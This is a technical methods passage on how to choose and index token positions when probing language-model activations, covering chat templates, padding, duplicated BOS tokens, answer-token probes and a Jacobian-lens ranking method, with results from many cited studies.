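In September 2026, Enouen and Galhotra used the same method to study whether positional encoding changes which mechanism a model relies on. For part of the study, they used the three small models from their probing experiment. Another group had trained these 665-million-parameter models with the same settings. The models differ in whether half the layers are local, attending only to the last 128 tokens, and in whether the full-attention layers have RoPE.

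Each prompt listed 20 objects in boxes, in the form "the hat is in Box C", and then asked which box one of the objects was in. The probes read the activation at each box letter at layer 15, the last layer before the models retrieve the answer. One probe predicted the item's place in the list, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. The other predicted which of 82 possible objects was in the box, where guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The researchers trained both probes on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

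They also copied last-token activations between 10,000 pairs of prompts per model to see how the models find the answer. These are the results for the models' final versions, trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Probe for place | Probe for object | Positional answers | Lexical answers | Reflexive answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, full attention | 94.9% | 99.1% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 1.4% | 22.1% |
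| RoPE, half local | 92.7% | 99.0% | 16.2% | 57.5% | 1.8% | 24.6% |
| RoPE only in local layers | 83.9% | 99.5% | 9.5% | 71.9% | 1.3% | 17.3% |

Local attention alone made little difference to how these models found the answer. Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers made the place in the list harder to read, and the model relied less on order and more on content.

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the weaker order information causes the shift towards content, but they did not test this by changing the order information directly. The probe also can't fully separate order from index because all items have the same form, so the seventh item is at nearly the same index in every prompt.

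Before turning to the three small models, they tested 22 public models on 29 tasks and divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. This ratio was between 0.59 and 1.85 in the 13 models that use RoPE in the same way in every layer, and between 0.28 and 0.53 in the nine that vary it between layers. The gap between the two groups is small and doesn't appear in every task. Many answers fit none of the three mechanisms, as many as 43% in one model. The ratio also depends on the task. The small RoPE model in the table has a ratio of only 0.26 because the boxes task favours content.

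The shift can help or harm retrieval. In their first versions, trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the model with RoPE only in local layers scored 58.3 on a collection of long-text tasks, compared with 47.1 for the model with RoPE and full attention. But when it had to pick one of four competing four-word keys, it was less accurate than the full-attention model, scoring 88.2% compared with 97.0% when the keys had no words in common, and 57.4% compared with 84.6% when they shared two. Reliance on content doesn't fully explain this, because the other model with local layers relied on order about as much as the full-attention model and still did worse.

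### Choosing the right sense for a research question

A useful rule is to list the edits to the text that shouldn't matter for the question, then choose a label that stays the same under all of them. Suppose the question is whether a model represents a subject as plural by the end of the subject. Adding an introductory sentence, an adverb or another name earlier in the text shouldn't matter, so the right label is role. If the question is how a model distinguishes the first name from the second, the right label is order. A study of previous-token heads needs distance, and a study of GPT-2's learned position vectors needs index.

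Using index in place of role can mix unrelated tokens. Two of Wang and colleagues' templates begin "Then, Mary and John" and "When Mary and John". Index 3 is "and" in the first and "John" in the second, so an average at that index combines a conjunction with a name. The researchers switched off parts of the model using averages, which they calculated separately for each template to avoid this problem.

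If each class in a dataset mostly uses one of these templates, a probe at index 3 can also separate the classes just by distinguishing "and" from a name.

Counting positions from the end has the same weakness. Enouen and Galhotra patched the question mark and colon of the question, along with two tokens of the chat template. The question mark is the eighth token from the end in Qwen2.5 but the twelfth in Qwen3, where the eighth is part of the chat template. They therefore matched tokens by role and looked up the offset for each model. When texts vary in length, each span likewise needs a label, which code then converts into an index.

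Labelling tokens by role doesn't remove the effects of index, distance and order. English subjects usually come before objects, so comparing the two also compares earlier positions with later ones.

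## Turning the chosen position into an array index

Libraries return activations as an array with one column per token, so code has to select a position by number rather than by a label such as "the second 'dog'". The most reliable way to get this number is to locate the word's characters in the text, then look up which tokens cover them.

### The procedure

A chat model doesn't receive the user's message on its own. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a template turns the list of messages into one sequence, with control tokens that mark who is speaking. The procedure therefore starts from the full text:

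1. Apply the model's own chat template. Include the generation prompt, the tokens that open the assistant's reply, if the model is about to answer.
2. Tokenize the resulting text once, without adding further special tokens, and record which characters each token covers.
3. Find the word's first and last characters in the text.
4. Collect every token that overlaps them and take the first or the last.
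5. Print the chosen token with its neighbours for 20 or so prompts.

In Hugging Face's Python library, the first four steps look like this:

```
text = tok.apply_chat_template(messages, tokenize=False,
                               add_generation_prompt=True)
enc  = tok(text, add_special_tokens=False,
           return_offsets_mapping=True)

a = text.rindex(message) + message.rindex("dog")
b = a + len("dog")
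hits = [i for i, (start, end) in enumerate(enc["offset_mapping"])
        if start < b and end > a]
first, last = hits[0], hits[-1]
```

The code tests for overlap rather than an exact match because some tokenizers include the space before a word in its token. A plain text search also finds "dog" inside "dogma", so it's worth counting the matches in each prompt.

If a word has several tokens, only the last token's activation can depend on the whole word. The first token is the right choice for studying what the model has computed before it reads the rest.

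### A worked example

The template of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 puts a start-of-turn token, "user" and a newline before the message, and five tokens after it. With no system message, and one token per word, the dog sentence gives 13 tokens:

| Index | From the end | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | start-of-turn |
| 1 | −12 | "user" |
| 2 | −11 | newline |
| 3 | −10 | "The" |
| 4 | −9 | "dog" |
| 5 | −8 | "chased" |
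| 6 | −7 | "another" |
| 7 | **−6** | "dog" (last content token) |
| 8 | **−5** | end-of-turn |
| 9 | −4 | newline |
| 10 | −3 | start-of-turn |
| 11 | −2 | "assistant" |
| 12 | **−1** | newline |

If the sentence ended with a full stop, the full stop would be at −6 and the second "dog" at −7. Without the generation prompt, the sequence would end at index 9, and −6 would be the first "dog". Printing only the token at −6 would show "dog" with or without the generation prompt, so step 5 also prints the neighbouring tokens.

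Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, describe an indexing error with this template. They wanted the last token of an answer option but read index −1, which is the same newline in every prompt. They corrected this by finding the last end-of-turn token and reading the token before it, and their probe's best accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%. They call the steering vector from the newline "essentially normalized noise", but the probe's roughly 93% accuracy on a two-way choice shows that the newline's activation did contain information. The choice of template token matters more in some studies than in others.

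*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that Gemma's template also has five tokens between the user's message and the reply, with "model" in place of "assistant". Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues could therefore match the Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 templates token by token in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They refer to the positions by name, for example "end-of-turn" and "role-marker".

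Templates can differ even within the Qwen family. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) shows a Qwen template in which the final newline is followed by a marker for the start of the model's reasoning. The paper notes that the Qwen3-32B version omits this marker. If the marker and a newline after it are one token each, the last content token moves from −6 to −8. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the assistant header also includes a marker for the end of the reasoning block, which moves the content further from the end.

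### Padding

Models process several prompts at once as a rectangular array, so shorter prompts need padding tokens on the left or right. An attention mask marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. If three padding tokens extend the 13-token prompt to 16 columns, three rules for finding the second "dog" give these results:

| Rule | Left padding | Right padding |
|---|---|---|
| Column 7 | first "dog" | second "dog" |
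| Column −6 | second "dog" | start-of-turn |
| Five columns before the last 1 in the mask | second "dog" | second "dog" |

*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds the last token from the mask in this way for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Summing the mask and subtracting 1 is a common shortcut, but it works only with right padding. Searching for the padding token's ID is also risky, because some tokenizers pad with the end-of-text token, which makes a real end-of-text token look like padding.

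These errors usually make the chosen token depend on the other prompts in the batch. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, rearranged batches for two text classifiers. None of the 64 predicted labels changed under rules that found the correct token, while between 3 and all 64 changed under rules that read a fixed column.

Padding can change the activation even when the index is correct. With left padding, the 13 real tokens are in columns 3 to 15. If the software uses column numbers as position numbers, a GPT-2-style model adds the position vectors for 3 to 15 instead of 0 to 12. Kasa and colleagues found that varying the amount of left padding changed 20.1% of predicted labels in GPT-2 classifiers but none of the 29,463 in a Qwen3 classifier, as expected for a model that uses RoPE.

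Numbering positions from the first real token fixes this. In GPT-2 classifiers trained with this numbering, padding changed none of 25,986 labels. Putting column numbers back into the same models changed 5,769 labels. But the numbering has to match the model's training. Switching a model trained on column numbers to the new numbering only at inference reduced accuracy by up to 9.88 percentage points.

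A simple test is to run a prompt alone and in a padded batch, then compare the activations at the chosen token. Both runs should use full 32-bit precision, where rounding differences are tiny. In bf16, a 16-bit format, changing only the batch size moved one predicted probability by 56.7 percentage points.

### A missing or duplicated BOS token

Many chat templates contain a BOS token and many tokenizers add one by default, so applying the template and then tokenizing the text with default settings can produce two. Hugging Face's documentation recommends doing both steps in one call, or stopping the tokenizer from adding special tokens, as in the code above.

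A duplicate BOS token is obvious in a printed list of tokens. *Special tokens inconsistency*, a forum thread about the model Aya-23-8B, shows a list that starts with two. In a Hugging Face discussion of a Llama model's preprocessor, the model's own example code produces the BOS token's ID, 128000, twice. A reply there says the duplicate doesn't seem to affect the model's quality much, which may be why the error often goes unnoticed.

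An extra BOS token shifts every later token by one position, so an index counted from the start points to the token before the intended one. An index counted from the end still points to the right token, but that token's activation may differ because the model has processed an extra token.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found this error in the published code of Attention Tracker. Attention Tracker detects malicious instructions hidden in external data by measuring how much attention the last token gives to the user's instruction and to the data. The second BOS token shifted both spans by one. The code also measured each span's length by tokenizing it separately with default settings, which added one to each length. Kawasaki and Lee switched off the extra special tokens in all three tokenizer calls.

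A duplicated BOS token accompanied a misleading probe result in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, August 2026). Yen had models split biographies into separate claims. Some biographies contained a deliberately altered year, which the models sometimes replaced with the year they had learned in training. Yen tested whether a probe trained on other conflicts between a text and a model's knowledge could detect the claims with replaced years.

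On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, with BOS duplicated, the probe had an AUC of 0.534 at layer 18, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.59, so it did no better than guessing. Correcting the duplication changed both the AUC and the selected layer. Yen doesn't interpret the corrected result, because the study didn't compare the Mistral probe with random directions. This caution is justified, because a high AUC alone would mean little. In the study's main model, Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of random directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on one comparison at the last layer.

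The number of positive examples also changed from 76 to 82. The case therefore shows that token handling affected the outcome, but not how much the extra BOS token alone lowered the AUC.

A missing BOS token causes different symptoms. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that without BOS, massive activations disappeared in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models and shrank in Gemma-3 models. All the Gemma models also predicted text less well. In Llama models without BOS, the first word has the massive activation instead, as "Summer" did in a Llama-2-7B test in *House of Cards* (2024). An unusually large norm at the first word is therefore a reason to check the input.

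### Before or after the model reads a token

The model uses the activation at each position to predict the next token, so researchers can confuse the activation that produces a generated token with the activation at that token's own position. In the worked example, the first word of the reply will be at index 13. The activation that produces it is at index 12, the final newline. The activation at index 13 also depends on the word.

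Confusion about the index often comes from saving activations during generation. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) saves the last position's activations at each step, just before the model predicts the next token. The first saved vector therefore belongs to the last token of the prompt, and the second to the first generated token. The last generated token has no saved activation, because generation stops before the model processes it. The paper pads each array with zeros to 96 steps, so for a shorter answer, index −1 is a vector of zeros.

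A researcher can check whether saved vectors are labelled with the wrong token by passing a vector from the last layer through the final normalisation (if the library hasn't already applied it) and the unembedding matrix. If the model generated the text by always choosing the most likely token, the highest-scoring token should be the one after the vector's labelled token. If it is the labelled token itself, the labels are off by one.

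*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) avoids the problem by generating the text first, then running the model once over the prompt and output together. Because of the causal mask, each position has the same activation as during generation, apart from rounding. This second run should reuse the generated token IDs, since converting them to text and back can produce different tokens.

### One word, different tokens

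Tokenizers split the same text differently. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) gives the example "347 + 231 =". Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 treat each number as one token, so the expression has four tokens. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split the numbers into digits, so it has eight. The first token of "347" is the whole number in Llama 3 but only "3" in Qwen 2, where its activation can't contain anything about the other two digits. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% report how their models tokenize numbers.

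The same word can also have different tokens within one model, depending on whether a space comes before it. In the list printed in the Aya thread, the token for "This" at the start of the message has no leading space, while the tokens for "is", "a" and "sample" each include one. A search for the ID of "dog" without a space would miss both occurrences of the word in the worked example. Comparing a word at the start of a message with the same word later may mean comparing two tokens with different input vectors. Printing the IDs as well as the text shows whether the tokens differ.

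### Layer and type of vector

The layer number also has to be unambiguous. Hugging Face's `hidden_states` list starts with the input vectors, so its entry 20 is the activation after 20 blocks. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use names that show where in a block they take each vector:

| Name | Where | Vector if the first block is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| `resid_pre` 20 | before the block | h(20,t) |
| `resid_mid` 20 | after attention, before the feed-forward network | mid(21,t) |
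| `resid_post` 20 | after the block | h(21,t) |

The last entry of `hidden_states` can differ from the others because the model's final normalisation has already been applied to it. This is the case in the library version Yen used, where the average norm falls from 393 at entry 27 to 273 at entry 28, the last entry. Entry 28 was also the only layer at which Yen's probe for Qwen2.5-7B beat random directions after correction for testing many layers, and it did so under only two of three ways of drawing those directions.

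A paper that calls its vectors "embeddings" should also state which of the word's three meanings it intends.

### A reproducible specification

A specification should give the rule for finding the position, and the resulting index as a check. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* lists a name, a rule and a method of combining vectors for each position. One entry is the average of the vectors at the last ten tokens of the user's turn, and another is the vector at the token halfway through the model's reasoning.

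*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) is a good example to follow for the remaining details. It applies the chat template, removes the end marker and any final full stop, and then reads each block's output at the last non-padding token, which is now the end of the answer. It numbers the blocks from 0 and states the numerical precision (bfloat16 for the model and float16 for the saved activations).

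For the second "dog" in the worked example, a full specification could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with the versions of the model, tokenizer and library |
| Input | one user message, no system message, chat template with generation prompt, no BOS token |
| Position | last token that overlaps the second "dog" in the user's message |
| Check | index 7 of 13 (−6), between "another" and end-of-turn |
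| Timing | after the model has read the token, in one pass over the full prompt |
| Padding | left, index found from the attention mask, positions numbered from the first real token |
| Vector | residual stream after 20 of 36 blocks, h(20,t), before any further normalisation; `hidden_states` entry 20 |
| Combination | none, one vector per prompt |
| Precision | 32-bit for the model and the saved activations |
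| Exclusions | number of prompts without exactly two matches for "dog" |

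## Choosing which token to probe

Because of the causal mask, the activation at "chased" is the same in "The dog chased another dog" and "The dog chased a car". A probe at that position therefore can't recover what the dog chased, only what the model predicts.

Later positions have more text to draw on. *Monkey Jump* (Prottasha, Kowsher et al., 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the last token's activation contains at least as much information about the whole sequence as any other activation in the same layer. One assumption is that each later activation gains at least as much information from the new token as it loses about the earlier ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last token is the best one to probe for a particular property, or that a simple probe can extract what its activation contains.

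### Before the answer

Chat models usually draw each token at random from their predicted probabilities. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and is right seven times. The activation at the last prompt token is identical in all ten runs, so a probe there gives every answer the same score. That score can predict the 70% success rate, but it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

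This limits the AUC of even a perfect probe. Suppose two questions have ten answers each, and nine answers to question A and three to question B are right. The 12 right and 8 wrong answers make 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A probe that outputs the exact success rates puts 63 of these pairs in the correct order and 3 in the wrong order, and it ties the 30 pairs where both answers belong to the same question. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (63 + 15)/96, or about 0.81.

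Greedy decoding removes this limit because the model always picks the most likely token, so the prompt determines the answer. A probe can still fail if the model hasn't computed the answer by that position.

Probes on tokens before the answer predict whether the model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on trivia questions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on other factual datasets but were weaker on school mathematics, with an AUC of about 0.6 to 0.7.

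*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates by sampling 50 answers per question from small Qwen models and 5 from GPT-OSS-20B. On competition mathematics, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates was 0.64 for two Qwen2.5-Math models. A linear model using only the question's words reached 0.47, so the wording alone reveals much of the predictable difference between questions.

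In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's correlation fell from 0.58 with little reasoning to 0.40 with a lot, possibly because a longer chain of reasoning leaves more for the model to work out after the probe's position. But the word-based model's correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25. This suggests that the success rates became harder to predict, perhaps because five samples give a noisy estimate.

A probe can sometimes predict the answer from a position before it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) predicted the model's final answer from the last token before any reasoning text, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. This is consistent with the limit on sampled answers, because if a model gives the same answer in nearly every run, predicting the most likely answer is nearly the same as predicting the actual one. For cases where the answer varies more between runs, *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026)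 predicts both the average of the later answer's activations and their distribution over many runs.

Waiting for the full answer may improve detection only a little. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector of wrong answers on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The detector's AUC was 0.049 higher with the full answer than with 5% of it. The detector had learned from complete answers, which may have made it less accurate on short fragments, so the benefit of waiting could be even smaller. A monitor that has to stop a bad reply before the user sees it may do well enough with an early position.

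### The main candidates

Papers use several names for the same positions. For example, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes a "to-be-generated" setting, before the answer exists, from a "second-last-token" setting, after the model has processed it. The table describes the common choices by role:

| Position | What its activation can depend on | Suitable question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
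| Last token of an entity's name | the name and the text before it | What does the model associate with this entity? | the text gives the property later |
| Punctuation at the end of a sentence | the whole sentence and the text before it | What did the sentence say? | the token may be an attention sink |
| Last content token of the user's message | the whole message | What is the message about? | the probe relies on the final words |
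| Turn-boundary token | the message and the fact that a reply comes next | What is the model about to do? | templates differ between models |
| Exact answer token | the prompt and the answer | Is this answer correct? | the answer is hard to locate |
| Last generated token | the whole reply | What is the reply like as a whole? | later text obscures the answer |

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often choose positions by such rules of thumb, and that a poor choice can make information look absent when it isn't. For example, a probe for a city's location can read the last token of the city's name, but in "Springfield, which is in Ohio", a probe for the state that the text mentions has to read a later token.

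Dimofte and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that models partly summarise sentiment at punctuation marks. But what the model has to do next seems to affect the activation more than the choice of punctuation mark does. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used prompts that ask whether a statement is correct and end with "Answer:". Replacing the colon with a full stop hardly changed the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, especially in later layers. Removing the "Answer" cue, however, made this direction similar to the one for statements without a question.

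Two positions a few tokens apart can contain different parts of one decision. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions. It probed the newline after the last option and the tokens of "Answer: (" that follow. The newline probes became accurate in the middle layers, while the probes at the answer cue became accurate only in later layers.

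In these prompts, the second option always has the letter B, so a probe could be using either the option's place in the list or its letter. To test this, the researchers shuffled the letters, left the option texts in order, and applied the same probes without retraining. In the middle layers, the newline probes still identified the place of the correct option but couldn't predict its new letter. Near the answer, late-layer probes predicted the new letter and no longer identified the place. Researchers should therefore probe the newline to find which option the model favours, and a position closer to the answer to predict the output letter.

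### The exact answer token

Early work on detecting wrong answers mostly probed the last token of the prompt or the reply. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) proposed probing the exact answer token instead, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, ignoring any text that follows. To find these tokens, they gave another language model a few examples and had it extract the answer from each reply.

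The study covered ten datasets and four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The models answered freely with greedy decoding, and the researchers excluded refusals. They trained a linear probe at each position to predict whether the answer was correct, and chose the layer separately for each position on validation data. These are the AUCs for the two instruction-tuned models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), pronoun resolution (Winobias) and mathematics:

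| Probe position | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: Math | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Winobias | Llama: Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-last generated token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer token | **0.85** | **0.92** | **0.92** | **0.83** | **0.93** | **0.95** |

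The exact answer token was best in every column, but its advantage varied a lot. On TriviaQA, probing it instead of the last generated token raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 in Mistral, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 in Llama. On the other two tasks, the gain was between 0.07 and 0.18 in both models.

For Mistral on TriviaQA, probing the last prompt token worked better than probing the last generated token, even though the last generated token could attend to the prompt and the whole reply. The AUC was high immediately after the prompt, fell as the reply went on, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again less strongly at the end. If the answer had several tokens, the last one was better than the first. The token just after the answer was about as good as the last answer token, so probing one position too far to the right would have done little harm here.

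These results come from models released by 2024, and the probes didn't transfer well between tasks that need different skills. The results are a good reason to include the exact answer token among the candidates, but it may not be the best one in a new model.

This token is hard to find in practice. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, object that the search requires the correct answer, which is unavailable when a detector is used on new questions. For open-ended replies, it also typically requires another language model, which adds computation. They propose using the last token of the first generated sentence instead. Detection was consistently better there than at the last generated token, which they attribute to repetition and drift late in the reply. Their rule can work only if the first sentence contains the answer, so it's a poor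 fit for models that reason before answering.

Another solution is to control the reply's format. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, replies end with a number, an actor's name or an option letter, depending on the task, so the answer is always in the same place.

A probe at the exact answer token doesn't necessarily compare the answer with the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 models on four datasets by blocking attention from later positions to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". They call an answer question-anchored if blocking changed the probe's verdict, and answer-anchored if it didn't.

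Sorting the answers by whether the verdict changed guarantees some difference between the groups, so a separate test is more informative. The researchers removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's scores changed substantially for question-anchored answers but barely changed for answer-anchored ones. The answer-anchored group also had more wrong answers and more questions about little-known people and things. For answer-anchored answers, the probe may mostly measure how plausible the answer is by itself. Anyone who uses an answer-token probe can run the same check.

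### The end of the message or the turn boundary

The last word of a user's message is only a few tokens away from the end of the chat template, but the two positions suit different questions. The indexing error that Rios-Sialer and colleagues corrected is a useful case. Each of their probing prompts contained a question and one possible choice. The choice was either short-term, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting", or long-term, such as "Culture-building and capability development", and the probe had to tell which. They also calculated a steering vector, the average activation for long-term choices minus the average for short-term ones. Moving from the final newline to the last token of the choice changed both results:

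| | Final newline | Last token of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best probe | about 93% | 99.2% |
| Norm of the steering vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |

The researchers conclude that the old vector was essentially noise and the new one about ten times as strong. Neither row fully supports this. The test set contained a fifth of the 300 pairs, or 120 prompts, so the probe made only about eight errors even at the newline, and one at the last token of the choice.

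The higher accuracy may also reflect the wording of the choice. The activation at the choice's last token depends directly on the final word and its neighbours. Accuracy at that token was already about 80% at the lowest layer probed, where the model has combined little of the context. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 50%, which rules out a probe that can fit any labels, but not one that relies on words such as "troubleshooting".

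The probe transferred to a second dataset with different vocabulary, where its accuracy at the best layer was above 95%. This is a better argument against a purely verbal explanation, and it suggests that the probe learned something general about short-term and long-term texts. But in both datasets, the label describes the text of a choice already in the prompt. The result is therefore evidence that the model represents the time horizon of a text, and little evidence of which horizon the model prefers.

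The norms are hard to compare because activations may vary by different amounts at the two positions. If activations at one position typically lie 100 from their average, the averages of two random groups of 300 activations would differ by about 100 × √(2/300), or 8, even with no real difference between the groups. If the typical distance were 10, the averages would differ by only about 0.8. Activations probably vary less at the final newline, where every prompt has the same token, than at the last word of the choice.

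A fairer comparison divides the vector's norm by the typical variation, or at least by the typical norm, at the same position. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a later study of similar preferences, reports steering strength as a percentage of the average residual-stream norm at the positions where it adds the vector.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues' own results also show why the turn boundary matters. In other prompts, the model had to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, often with a stated time horizon. They plotted the main directions of variation at layer 31 for four template tokens. The activations for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the end-of-turn token but formed clearly separate groups at "assistant", three tokens later. The plots don't measure accuracy on new prompts, but they suggest that the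 choice becomes easier to read in the template tokens that the correction moved away from. The last content token is appropriate for studying the user's text, but a study of the model's own choice should include the template tokens.

Gilg and colleagues did include them in their study of models' preferences under different personas. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between two tasks, and used the choices to calculate how strongly each model favoured each task. Linear probes then predicted this value from a prompt containing only one task.

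Gilg and colleagues compared the end-of-turn token, the role marker ("model" in Gemma, "assistant" in Qwen) and the final newline. In Gemma, the correlations between predicted and actual values differed by less than 0.01 across the three positions. In Qwen, the role marker and the newline were slightly better than the end-of-turn token. They therefore chose the end-of-turn token for Gemma and the final newline for Qwen. The position that produced "noise" in one Qwen model was among the best in another.

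In a sweep over 20 layers of Gemma, the best probe correlation was 0.835 at the role marker and 0.825 at the end-of-turn token, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. The researchers chose the end-of-turn token partly because interventions had their largest effects with its probe.

This study has stronger controls for wording. Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of a task but not Gemma's or Qwen's preferences, and this probe predicted the preferences less well. They also gave Gemma two personas and tested both on the same harmful and harmless requests, with replies already filled in. With the default persona, the first probe scored the harmless versions higher by 4.52 on average. With an evil persona, it scored the harmful versions higher by 1.15, while the text-embedding probe still scored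 the harmless versions higher. The wording of the requests and replies alone can't explain this reversal.

### Ranking positions without labels

A chat template has only a few candidate positions, but a reasoning chain can have thousands, and the useful ones differ from chain to chain. In November 2026, Dimofte and colleagues proposed a way to rank them without labels or trained probes. It uses the Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, which estimates the words that an intermediate activation makes the model likely to produce. Leaving out the final normalisation, the calculation is:

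```
lens(l,t)     = softmax( W_U J(l) h(l,t) )

loudness(l,t) = log( sum of lens(l,t)[v] over all tokens v in V )
```

The matrix J(l) describes how a small change to the activation after block l affects the activations in the last layer, averaged over many positions and texts. Multiplying h(l,t) by J(l) gives a vector that the unembedding matrix W_U can turn into token scores. V is a list of tokens related to the property being studied, such as "left", "right" and "up" for direction of movement. If these tokens have a total probability of 0.06 at one position and 0.001 at another, the loudness values are about −2.8 and −6.9, so the method ranks the first position higher.

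The method has three steps:

1. Build the token list. Dimofte and colleagues started with a few words, added tokens with similar spellings or meanings, and removed some false matches by hand. This gave 446 direction tokens for GPT-OSS-20B.
2. Calculate the average loudness at each layer and select the loudest layer.
3. At that layer, select the loudest positions in each text.

They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had to find their way through a grid and reasoned at length before each move. To label a position, the researchers cut off the reasoning there and forced the model to name its next move. Probes had to predict this move from the activation, with four possible answers. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes trained on random positions, so that the training data didn't favour the loud ones:

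| Positions used for testing | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Loudest by J-Lens | 75.1% | 43.2% |
| Loudest by logit lens (without J(l)) | 69.8% | 42.1% |
| Random | 65.5% | 34.7% |

Probe accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so the presence of direction words at loud positions does not fully explain the result. Loudness also predicted how well a probe could tell whether the goal was to the left or the right, which shows that the result didn't depend on using the model's own answer as the label. Loudness for words about the grid's contents did not predict accuracy for direction.

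The advantage over punctuation is smaller. In a separate comparison, the researchers selected one position per sentence in GPT-OSS-20B, which kept the positions about equally far through the reasoning. A linear probe trained on random positions was 57.0% accurate at the loudest token of each sentence, 51.8% at the final punctuation mark and 50.9% at a random token. But a probe trained on punctuation reached 58.0% there, compared with 60.6% for a probe trained and tested on the loudest tokens. A researcher who can train a separate probe for sentence endings would gain only 2.6 percentage points by using the loudest tokens instead.

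Loudness shows where to probe, but not what the activation contains. The lens itself predicted the move correctly in only 26.6% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% for Qwen, compared with 25% for guessing. It also helped little in choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, it selected layer 15, while the best probe was at layer 17, and accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20.

Probes trained only on loud positions did worse at other positions. On random positions in GPT-OSS-20B, they were 60.9% accurate, compared with 65.5% for probes trained on random positions. Dimofte and colleagues therefore recommend training on a broad sample and using loudness to decide where to apply the probe.

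The evidence so far covers one property in one kind of task. A second test, on the layout of the grid, was inconclusive because probes did poorly at every set of positions. The method also works only for properties that a list of words can express. Directions are easy to express this way, but it's less clear which words should indicate that a statement is false or that a user is testing the model. Fitting the lens takes most of the computation, but researchers can reuse the fitted lens for other properties in the same model.

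### Sweeping positions on validation data

When there are only a few candidate positions, it's usually practical to train a probe at each one. A sound sweep has five steps:

1. **List the positions by role before training any probes.** For a chat model, the list could include the last content token, every turn-boundary token and the end of the answer. Add one position before the text that determines the property. If a probe succeeds there, the dataset probably gives the label away in some other manner.
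2. **Split the data into training, validation and test sets, and keep related texts together.** Rios-Sialer and colleagues put both choices for a question in the same set, because a probe could otherwise exploit the shared wording. Sampled answers to the same question also belong together.
3. **Train the same type of probe on the same texts at every layer and position.** If a position is missing from some texts, compare positions only on texts that have all of them.
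4. **Choose the layer and position on the validation set, then measure the chosen probe once on the test set.** Lugoloobi and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which takes turns holding out a fifth of the training data, to choose the layer, the position within the chat template and the strength of regularisation.
5. **Repeat the sweep with two baselines.** One uses shuffled labels and the other a classifier that has only the text up to each position. A probe that does no better than the text classifier gives no reason to think that the model has computed anything beyond the wording.

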